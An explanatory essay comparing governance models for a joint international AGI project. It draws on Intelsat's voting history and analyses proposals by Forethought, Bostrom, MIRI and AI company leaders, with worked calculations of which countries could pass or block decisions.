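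As new members joined, the founders' quotas shrank, but the thresholds stayed at 12.5 and 8.5. Once the newcomers held about 4.4 votes in total, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan in giving the United States the 12.5 votes it needed from others, without any European support. At the 17-vote limit, the newcomers could supply those votes alone. As Intelsat grew, the United States would lose votes but gain more possible partners, while the Europeans would find it harder to block decisions.

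The allies did benefit from an approval requirement like the one in the five-state example, because Comsat could not place a large contract or launch a satellite until enough of them voted for it. But the rule for contracts did not apply to those Comsat had already signed, including the one for Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, which launched in April 1965.

### What the allies changed

According to Forethought, the Committee took most decisions unanimously. This is hard to interpret, because Comsat may have adjusted its proposals to win the allies over, or the allies may have stopped objecting when they expected to be outvoted.

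An early dispute fits the second explanation better. Joseph Pelton, a former Comsat and Intelsat official, describes it in Quest's *Commercial Space* (2025). NASA needed to communicate with ships in the Atlantic for its crewed space flights, and offered to pay for a slightly upgraded version of Early Bird. Reinhold Steiner, the Swiss representative, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that Switzerland and many other European countries could use. After a heated discussion, the Committee agreed to build NASA's satellite first, and the larger model followed in 1968. John Johnson, the chairman who won the members over, was a vice-president of Comsat, which also held the American votes and managed the system.

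The allies did not get much of the industrial work either. Under the agreement, the Committee was to spread contracts roughly in line with quotas, but only among bids of comparable quality, price and speed. American companies usually had the better bid. By 1972 the United States was providing about 52% of Intelsat's capital and receiving about 92% of its spending.

European governments had more success before they joined Intelsat. In early 1964 the Pentagon and Comsat were discussing a system that would serve both commercial customers and the American military. The European governments called the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in a system half reserved for the US military, according to a US State Department memorandum. The American armed forces ended up with separate satellites. European opposition wasn't the only reason, since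 Chet Holifield, the congressman who chaired the subcommittee on military operations, also opposed sharing. The Europeans had no votes at the time, so their influence came from the possibility that they would refuse to join.

Membership brought benefits that did not depend on winning votes. Members received a return on their investment and free access to technical information from Intelsat's contracts. The annual charge for a voice circuit fell from $64,000 in 1965 to $10,000 by the early 1980s, Quest reports, though many national telephone monopolies kept the savings instead of cutting their customers' bills. Membership was therefore more useful to governments that mainly wanted cheap, reliable service than to those that wanted to change American plans.

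### The renegotiation

The interim agreements required the Committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference on them within three months. The permanent arrangements had to give every member an opportunity to help determine general policy. Talks began in February 1969. The final text grew out of a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, two of the countries the United States had brought in to balance Europe.

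The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and ended Comsat's veto. Intelsat itself took over the management from Comsat after a transition that lasted until 1979. The agreements also replaced the single Committee with three bodies:

- **The Assembly of Parties** was for governments, each of which had one vote.
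- **The Meeting of Signatories** was for the organisations that had invested in the system. Some were government ministries and others were companies, such as Comsat.
- **The Board of Governors** oversaw day-to-day management. Members qualified for seats through their investment shares.

The non-American members thus gained both equal votes in one body and a larger share of the weighted votes elsewhere.

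It is not obvious why the United States agreed to this. The interim agreements obliged it to hold a conference, but they remained in force until something replaced them. The United States kept its majority for three years past the January 1970 target for replacing them, and it could have tried to keep it longer.

Forethought's explanation is that the United States had expected to lose influence and cared most about the early decisions. The most important was the type of satellite. The government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and can serve simple ground stations in poor countries. By 1969 it had them, with global coverage in time for the moon landing. Refusing to compromise would also have become riskier over time, because members could leave with three months' notice and Europe was starting to develop its own satellites. In a 1968 paper, the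 US government noted that almost all members had at some point wanted larger shares.

The United States' rockets still gave it power that no vote could take away. The definitive agreements allowed members to set up regional satellite systems after consulting Intelsat, whose findings were not binding. But in 1971 the United States said it would launch a European regional satellite only if two thirds of Intelsat's members had approved it. Europe had no suitable rocket, so an unfavourable finding became a real obstacle even though it was not binding. When France and West Germany needed an American launch for their Symphonie satellite in 1974, they had to confirm that it was experimental and promise to follow Intelsat's decisions if they put it into regular use. By then European governments had decided to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

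### Interim agreements for AI

Intelsat is a good precedent for starting with an interim agreement and renegotiating it later. A small group can agree quickly if it postpones the hardest questions, and speed may matter a great deal if AGI is close. The leader controls the early decisions, and the others are promised a larger role later.

The exchange worked for satellites because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. An AI leader might instead use its models to build better ones and pull further ahead. Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to make the exchange. Even if it promised to renegotiate, the other members might have less bargaining power at the second conference than at the first.

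Non-frontier states could protect themselves by having the leader's permission to run the project expire on a fixed day unless members approved a permanent agreement. Delay would then hurt the leader instead of helping it, as delay helped the leader under Intelsat's rules. An expiry date would protect them much less if the leader could take the technology and carry on alone.

Conceding the early decisions is also a problem. Intelsat's were about orbits and contracts, and a poor choice would have wasted money. In an AGI project, they might include what goals to give the system and whether to train it at all. A larger vote ten years later would do little to make up for having no influence over an irreversible choice.

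### How the arrangement ended

Intelsat was supposed to be a single global system, and sharing control of it was valuable only while it had few competitors. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, and regional ones in the 1980s. In 1983 American companies started applying to the US regulator for permission to run rival international satellites.

The Reagan administration allowed this in 1984. It tried to limit the newcomers to private business traffic, but Quest explains that the limit was easy to evade because companies could route ordinary calls through their office exchanges. Intelsat's other members could vote on its own satellites but not on which competitors the United States licensed.

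Fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic between rich countries. Intelsat had to cut its prices on those routes, and because its rules barred price discrimination, it also had to cut them for poor countries, which would otherwise have paid much more. Rich members became less interested in supporting the system. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the original American motive. A US Senate committee called for privatisation "as rapidly as possible", and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

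The arrangement lasted 37 years in its two forms, a respectable record for an international organisation. But it depended on continued American interest, which the allies could not preserve with their votes once the technology and politics had changed.

### Where satellites and AGI differ

**Military value.** Satellites had important military uses, but armed forces could build their own systems and leave Intelsat to commercial work. Even so, American export controls made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. Military and commercial AGI would be much harder to separate. Forethought expects AGI's military value to make sharing harder and suggests limiting membership to close allies, perhaps the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That might make a deal possible, but it would exclude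 Japan, the Netherlands and nearly every other non-frontier state.

The American government had paid for much of the early satellite research and controlled every American rocket. It created Comsat by law before the company had any satellites, so it could design the company around an international agreement. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, already exist, and private owners hold nearly all the advanced chips. To offer allies 39% of the votes on a training run, the government would first need control over the run. Getting that control would probably take new legislation and a fight with some of the country's most valuable companies.

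**Dependence on allies.** The United States needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies for satellites and to build or permit ground stations, but it did not need their technology. For AI, it relies on chips made by TSMC in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. This gives a few allies more bargaining power than any European government had in 1964, so they could reasonably ask for more than Intelsat's 12.5 votes. They could also hold out for longer. Forethought thinks the Intelsat talks went so quickly partly because bargaining power was so unequal.

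## How stake-weighted voting would work in a joint AGI project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) proposes a joint AGI project modeled on Intelsat and includes a draft treaty in plain English. William MacAskill, the Forethought philosopher who wrote it, calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. But unlike most proposals of this kind, it gives enough numbers to work out which countries could pass or block a decision.

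The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that an international project can deliver most of its benefits by giving other countries real influence over just a few decisions and leaving the rest to the United States.

### Members and shares

The project's nine founders would be the Five Eyes partners plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to take part. China, other countries, the European Union and large companies could join later.

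Member countries would agree not to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations unless the project approved. They would also accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
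| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Later members that buy shares | 23%, sold in stages | Countries yes, companies no |

A country in good standing receives some equity even if it never joins the project. Good standing means that it has not attacked the members or trained a model above the limit without permission. MacAskill says votes follow equity, but he also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so it is unclear whether a non-member could vote. The calculations here assume that one could.

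The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. He wants the project to fund runs several times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. For a $1 trillion run, the eight allies would together owe about $150 billion.

### What counts as a major decision

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision that need two thirds of the votes:

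- which company to hire to develop AGI
- limits on the model's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave (one limit might stop it from being loyal to a single country or person)
- when to deploy a model
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to turn away an applicant that would invest and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
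- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

The members would also need two thirds to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which sets the safety conditions for developing stronger models.

The list does not include starting or pausing a training run, or letting an American company train a large model outside the project. Unless the scaling policy restricted these decisions, the United States could make them with its own votes. The draft also doesn't specify whether "deploy" includes using a model inside the project. If internal use isn't covered, the allies would have no say over it.

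As in the five-state example, the allies' votes protect them best when the project needs permission to act, such as before releasing weights. But the United States could block any attempt to enforce the treaty against it, because the other holders have only 48 points combined. It could also block a proposed limit on the model's constitution. The draft doesn't specify what the constitution would contain if the members failed to agree.

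### Counting to two thirds

A major decision needs 66.7 of the 100 points. The United States and the eight other founders together have 67, so they can pass any major decision. The remaining holders have a combined 33, just too few to block one.

Because this margin is so small, the split among the eight allies matters, and MacAskill doesn't specify it. If they had equal shares, each would hold 1.875 points. If one of them objected, the remaining founders would have 65.1 points and need another 1.5 from outside the group. If the shares followed the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 points, and the other founders would still have enough votes if it objected.

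The United States always needs 14.7 points from other members, slightly more than the 12.5 it needed in Intelsat, but these don't have to come from its fellow founders. If countries that bought 15 of the 23 points for sale voted with the United States, a proposal would pass even if all eight allies objected.

The draft has no rule for whether companies' non-voting shares count toward the total. Suppose that companies buy some of the 23 points. If the project leaves their shares out of the total, the United States reaches two thirds by itself once companies hold 22 points, because 52 is two thirds of 78. If the total stays at 100, the United States needs at least one of the eight allies to reach 66.7 once companies hold more than 18.3 points, which gives the allies a joint veto.

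Unsold shares raise this problem from the first day. Before anyone buys any of the 23 unsold points, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 existing points, or 67.5%. If only existing shares counted, it could choose the company that builds AGI without any allied votes.

### The founders' test

MacAskill's summary includes a further condition that would close these gaps. At least two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, would also have to agree to a major decision, with the United States counting as one founder. The draft treaty text omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes.

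The table shows how it would work if the eight allies held equal shares.

| Allies objecting | Founders in favour | Points those founders hold | Points still needed from other holders | Passes the founders' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 67.0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 8 | 65.1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 63.3 | 3.4 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 61.4 | 5.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 59.5 | 7.2 | No |
| 8 | 1 | 52.0 | 14.7 | No |

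Any four allies could block a major decision, however little equity they had. The United States would therefore need the support of at least one of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

The founders' test would help the eight allies more than a larger equity share. To block a decision through equity alone, they would need more than 33.3 points, over twice the 15 that MacAskill gives them. If they negotiated an increase to 20, the United States could still get the votes it needs elsewhere. With the founders' test, they could block a decision even with 5 points.

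The treaty text omits the founders' test, which is a serious gap. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so under the draft the United States and holders of another 14.7 points could rewrite the voting rules over the objections of all eight allies. A government negotiating over this text should insist on the founders' test before it argues about percentages. MacAskill would also protect the founders' rights with off-switches and split model weights.

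The test does not help countries outside the nine. France, India and Brazil could affect a major decision only when the founders disagreed. The United States would then need at most 5.3 of the 33 points held outside the founding group, and it could seek them from whichever countries wanted the least in return.

### MacAskill's case for an American majority

MacAskill's main reason for giving the United States 52% is feasibility. The country already dominates AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to a joint project is American control, through private companies or a partnership between those companies and the government. A US majority would also make ordinary decisions faster.

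MacAskill thinks that in return for US concessions, other countries would share the cost, let their researchers take part and guarantee the supply of chips. US allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. He recommends that they form a coalition before they approach Washington, much as the Europeans did before the Intelsat talks.

How well this works depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they expect it to be like electricity or the internet, cost-sharing is a large part of a joint project's appeal. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, they might accept much larger costs, and other countries' threats would become more believable. MacAskill thinks the second belief would make a joint project more likely, but that leaders are more likely to hold the first.

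The project's voting rules could govern much more than a laboratory. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project might become a de facto world government if an intelligence explosion gave it an overwhelming lead. The note therefore favours several governments over one, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

The note also argues for weighted votes, with the weights fixed in advance. With one vote per country, about a hundred smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could take over by creating large numbers of digital citizens. Fixed weights prevent that, but according to the note, they could become badly out of proportion over time.

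If the project did become a world government, the United States, with 52% of the vote and about 4% of the world's people, would make all the ordinary decisions, though the other founders could stop major ones. MacAskill answers that the arrangement is temporary. Under the draft treaty, the members would make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. But five years after AGI could be very late, since on Forethought's own account the project might already have decided what happens to the world. The draft also doesn't say what happens if the members miss the deadline, and under Intelsat's interim agreements, delay left the American majority in place.

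MacAskill only tentatively supports an international AGI project. He worries that, compared with well-regulated private development, it would be an unusual form of government, that bureaucracy might lead to worse decisions, and that it could concentrate power. In a footnote, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe.

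### Buying shares instead of joining a treaty

Votes could also be tied to investment without a treaty. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that private companies should develop AGI and that people and governments around the world should buy shares in them. He presents this more as an improved version of what already exists than as a new institution. He is not highly confident in the model and offers it for comparison with others.

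In his fullest example, one American company leads the field and sells shares worldwide. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, can invest, with a cap of perhaps 20% of the company for any one country. The United States regulates the company but promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

The shares could come in classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread. Still, a large investment might buy few votes under such a scheme. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, a government that owned 20% of the company in one-vote shares would have less than 2% of the votes.

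Bostrom lists other ways for foreign governments to influence the company, most of which don't depend on owning shares. They could regulate its products at home, press Washington through diplomacy, or sue in American courts if the company had a legal public mission and neglected it. As a last resort, they could seize any data centres it had on their territory.

The host government would have much more power than any foreign shareholder. It could block a product or shut down the development of stronger models. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can already stop foreigners from buying a controlling stake, and sometimes a large minority one. It can also restrict their votes and their access to information. If Japan and the Netherlands wanted to vote their shares against a release that the US government favoured, it could influence whether those shares carried votes.

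### Anthropic's shares as a test

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 tested part of Bostrom's model. Anyone with access to the American market can now own part of a leading frontier developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, sets out what the new owners can decide.

The company has five classes of shares. The public bought Class A, which carries one vote per share. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Class A shares split the other 49.9%, however many of them exist. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the filing's warning that Class A shareholders will usually be unable to change the result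 of any vote.

Shareholders as a whole don't control the board either. The general vote fills three of its seven seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, fills the other four through a special share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

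If Canada bought a fifth of the Class A shares, it would have about 10% of the general vote, and the founders could outvote it except in unusual circumstances. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, that share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, Lichtenberg reports. The founders' share also disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Canada would then have a fifth of the vote for three directors, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

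Buyers in the public offering paid $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Even a government that had bought all of those shares would have had fewer votes than the founders' single share carried.

Some of Anthropic's most important partners have no general vote. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which entitle holders to a share of profits but carry no votes except where the law requires them. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of Class N shares to seven companies, including TSMC Partners, an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. TSMC got no general vote with these shares despite its position in the supply chain, so a foreign pension fund that asks for votes is unlikely to get them.

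Anthropic is preparing to give its founders extra voting power, as other technology companies have done. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

Bostrom expected some of this, noting that insiders hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta and suggesting special share classes to let founders keep control after a listing. But he counted foreign shareholders' votes as an advantage of his model. Anthropic's listing brought it closer to that model in who can own the company, but hardly at all in who can control it.

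The founders' share also weakens Bostrom's argument about fairness. He compares the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. An American state project, with equal influence for all Americans and none for anyone else, would score about 0.96. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so it looks somewhat fairer. But if seven people hold 50.1% of the votes and the rest are distributed as unequally as shares in general, the score rises to between 0.95 and 0.96, which almost eliminates the difference. Even that score understates the founders' power, because 50.1% of the votes is enough to win every decision.

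The listing suggests that founders who can raise money without giving up control will do so, and that governments would have to require voting rights rather than wait for companies to offer them. It is only one case, so it can't show that open investment must fail as a way of sharing control.

Anthropic's trust holds a special share that lets it choose most of the board without owning any of the profits. A company could issue a similar share to a group of allied governments and attach a veto over the release of model weights. Bostrom mentions such "golden shares" in a footnote, though he treats one in a government's hands as a step towards nationalisation. The allies would again need something to bargain with, because the founders would have to agree to issue the share or the US government would have to make them.

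### Objections to both models

Bostrom criticised the idea of an "Intelsat for AGI" in 2025, before MacAskill published his full design. He argued that a treaty would be slow to negotiate, that many governments would struggle to find the money, and that existing AI companies would prefer their own projects to contract work for an international body. He added that creating such a body would not, by itself, stop anyone from building a competitor.

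MacAskill's design addresses some of the objections. It lets companies invest, which would raise money and might make them less hostile. It also bans members from training frontier models for AI research outside the project, and excludes countries that break the rules from AI-related trade. The objection about speed is harder to answer, because even Intelsat took two years to set up, and its founders had no existing industry to take over.

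Bostrom concedes that a treaty has some advantages. Countries might see a government-run project as more legitimate than a foreign corporation. They might also keep more of the profits, since a company mostly pays tax where it is incorporated.

Forethought's note on world government makes a broader case against private control of AGI, which also applies to Bostrom's model, though the note doesn't mention it. Companies' rules were not designed to govern political power and have never been tested on it. A chief executive with control of AGI might outwit the board or ignore the shareholders. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would govern everybody else. The note also predicts that the host government would step in once a company became powerful enough, so a state project would emerge anyway, in haste and without the allies.

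In an online discussion of his paper, Bostrom replied that a government laboratory could also be used to seize power. Under his model, both the company and the host government would have to approve a dangerous project, whereas a state project needs only the government's approval. Requiring the company's approval as well is a real safeguard, but both vetoes would be held in the same country, so a non-frontier state would benefit only when the company or the host government happened to share its concerns.

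Some readers objected to the model's effect on who gets rich and powerful. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, argued that Bostrom's model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors whose work had increased the risk of catastrophe. Dai recalled that small investors like him would have had no votes in that funding round, because they would have invested through a pooled fund whose manager cast the votes. Bostrom answered that governments could tax extreme gains heavily, but that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules. Higher taxes would redistribute the money without changing who holds the votes.

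Neither model is much use to a country that wants to prevent AGI altogether. MacAskill's project exists to build AGI, and Bostrom accepted in the same discussion that anyone who wants to stop it completely should look for a different arrangement.

The two proposals also differ over which American promises other countries can trust. Bostrom thinks property rights are safer than treaties. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed agreements on atomic energy that promised full cooperation after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law cutting Britain off from the technology. Even a ratified treaty gives foreigners no remedy in American courts if Congress later overrides it by law. But the Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue.

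One reader replied that the Trump administration had made every American guarantee worthless. Bostrom called this an overstatement, since international investors still wanted American assets. He argued that if investors trust American property law more than other American commitments, that supports his case for relying on shares.

But the US Constitution protects the value of property better than it protects control over it. In Bostrom's example of a broken treaty, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868, then seized the land after gold was discovered there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation, on the same constitutional grounds that would protect a foreign shareholder. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. If the US government took over an AGI company, foreign governments with shares in it could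 expect to be paid, but they would have no right to get their votes back.

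## Third view: the leading states decide and the others are consulted

Some people would give non-frontier states no vote. They want the United States, alone or with China, to make decisions about frontier AI after consulting other countries. Their practical argument is that AI develops too fast for a large board to keep up, and that the most important evidence is too sensitive to show to dozens of governments.

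### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, has worked out the most detailed version of this view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four of its researchers, proposes a coalition of states under an Executive Council. The council would at first have two members, the United States and China.

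- The council would set policy and the budget, approve challenge inspections, and appoint the director-general of a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day.
- Any decision to do something new would need consensus. If the two disagreed, nothing would change.
- Either member could veto a decision of the technical body alone.
- The council could invite selected countries to debate an issue and give them the sensitive information they needed for it. They would have no vote.

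Weeks earlier, the institute's leaders had published a draft treaty with *If Anyone Builds It*. That treaty had a fifteen-seat council without vetoes and a conference of all parties that elected ten of the council's members. Scher and colleagues drop the conference and reduce the council to two seats.

Countries outside the council would take on the same duties as the two inside it. No party could allow a training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 for all sixteen in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Parties would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. A country that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips, and the coalition could impose sanctions or disrupt its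 projects if it tried to build superintelligence. Only council members would pay for the regular budget.

Scher and colleagues defend the small council mainly on the grounds that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and they think the rules should reflect that power. They add that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve each change. They allow for more than two members, since states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the council later, and they leave the choice to the negotiators. They also say the council emulates the IAEA's Board, which oversees nuclear safeguards. That comparison is weak, because the Board has 35 members and neither the United States nor China can block its decisions.

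The United States and China would still depend on other countries. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt globally, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. So nearly every other government would have to enforce a ban it had no vote on. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to sign once they understand the danger, with access to AI infrastructure as a reward and sanctions as pressure. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not sign, but it would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material.

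Deadlock in the council would do non-frontier states fairly little harm, since the ban stays in force until both members agree to change it. Agreement is the greater risk to them, because if Washington and Beijing decided together that superintelligence had become safe or valuable enough, they could raise the training limits, and other countries could at most comment. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, such as many years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but they leave the details open, and under their rules the council would settle them.

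The proposal would be much better if the two members could tighten limits by themselves but needed the approval of, say, half the other parties to loosen one. This would not slow the response to an emergency, because loosening a safety limit is not urgent.

The invitations to debate are worth less than they seem because the council chooses whom to invite. If each invitation counts as a new decision, both members have to agree to it, so China could exclude Japan and the United States could exclude Russia.

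Consensus also makes the council hard to enlarge. A third member would get the same veto as the founders, so the founders would have good reason to refuse new members. The Netherlands, for instance, would go from having no vote to being able to block any decision. The UN Security Council avoids this problem by not giving every member a veto. Its five permanent members each have one, but a resolution also needs nine of the fifteen votes, a requirement that Forethought attributes to pressure from small countries. The permanent members therefore need support from at least four of the ten elected members, and any seven elected members can block a resolution together. An AI council could likewise give the United States and China a veto each and the other members a joint veto.

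### The proposals of 2026

American company heads and the White House put forward several plans in 2026. These plans are much vaguer than a draft treaty, but they also leave the decisions to Washington or the companies.

At the G7 summit in France in June, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led coalition against the risks of AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The reported call leaves open whether Canada would have a vote in such a coalition or only attend its meetings.

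A week earlier, the United States had halted the release of an Anthropic model, according to BetaKit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Washington restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice in about five weeks. These cases are good evidence for the third view. A government with power over a company can stop a release faster than an international board can. But if Washington had approved the Anthropic model's release, no other government could have halted it.

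In July, more than 1,200 AI company employees who wanted a slowdown also asked the US government to help build the tools for one, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by the companies' own boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

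Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The White House has, however, taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would keep the two governments informed, but running a treaty together would require much more cooperation.

Amodei's plan of November 2026 is the most detailed of the company proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The last element would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over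 safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) explains that Amodei addressed the plan to federal lawmakers. The American government would therefore hold a decision right over two of the most important choices a developer makes.

An earlier version of the plan comes closer to including other countries. In September, Amodei proposed that "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI". That could include the governments of Japan and Canada, but Amodei doesn't propose a voting rule. Coordination with China is a separate step in the same plan, assigned to the United States alone.

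Hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want frontier developers to agree on limits to how much smarter than people superintelligence may become (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. One suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

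Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman calling their promise never to surrender human control "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Neither of their two principles gives any government a vote, so formal control would stay with the people who run the laboratories. The Canadian education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if rival companies hold one another to the limits, but companies could raise a limit whenever they felt confident enough, and they have strong commercial reasons to feel confident.

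None of these plans gives a non-frontier state a vote, though such states could still benefit from them. If Washington blocks a model that would help terrorists make a pathogen, Kenya is safer too. But Washington's interests can differ from Kenya's. Washington might accept a risk because American companies would earn the profits, or withhold a safe model from countries that want it.

Some people in the industry doubt that Washington would use its power well. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy advocate who had recently visited California said that staff at frontier developers worried that the American government was not "a reliable, good-faith actor". This evidence is second-hand, and BetaKit could not name the speaker under the meeting's rules, but it suggests that some of the people closest to the technology would like other governments to have more influence.

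### Does a smaller council decide faster?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. AI models, by contrast, could hardly write one sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the leading AI companies' software. The comparison is fair, but it applies to the US Congress as much as to an international board. It shows that somebody must be able to act quickly, but not that it has to be a frontier state.

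In a 2014 paper that Forethought summarises, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes explain voting rules as a trade-off between two costs. Decision costs are the time and effort of getting enough states to agree. Exploitation costs fall on the states that lose the vote. Requiring a larger majority raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs.

In a two-member council that works by consensus, neither the United States nor China can be outvoted, so they have no exploitation costs. Every other country is in the same position as a state that has been outvoted, so the council's trade-off looks good only if one ignores those countries.

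The leading states might not decide quickly either, because speed depends on the voting rule as well as the number of members. Suppose each member has the same chance of supporting an urgent proposal, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the proposal passes.

| Chance that each member agrees | Two members, consensus | Fifteen members, simple majority | Fifteen members, consensus |
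|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.003% |
| 70% | 49% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 81% | More than 99.9% | 21% |

A board of fifteen that votes by majority is more likely to act than a council of two that needs consensus. This holds even though allied governments tend to vote together. If all fifteen always voted the same way, and each had a 50%, 70% or 90% chance of supporting a proposal, the board would pass it with that same probability. A council of two whose members decided independently would pass it less often.

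The drawback of the larger board is that its majority could pass a limit that the United States or China then ignored. Forethought associates unanimity with high compliance, which makes sense because every member has agreed to what it must do. So consensus between the two leaders helps more with compliance than with speed.

Posner and Sykes also give supporters of a small council a better argument. They predict that groups of similar states will accept low voting thresholds, while groups that mix rich and poor states will insist on higher ones. If so, the governments founding a broad AI board might never agree to decide by simple majority. They could end up with a threshold near the one in the right-hand column of the table, where almost nothing passes.

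Data on existing organisations fit this theory only loosely. Blake and Payton (2015) studied about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought reports that they found unanimity was more likely in smaller organisations and those dealing with security, while the founders' level of democracy made no significant difference. The two-member council fits this pattern because it is small and deals with security. But Blake and Payton's data show which rules states were willing to sign, not how fast those rules worked. NATO, which has about thirty members, also decides by unanimity.

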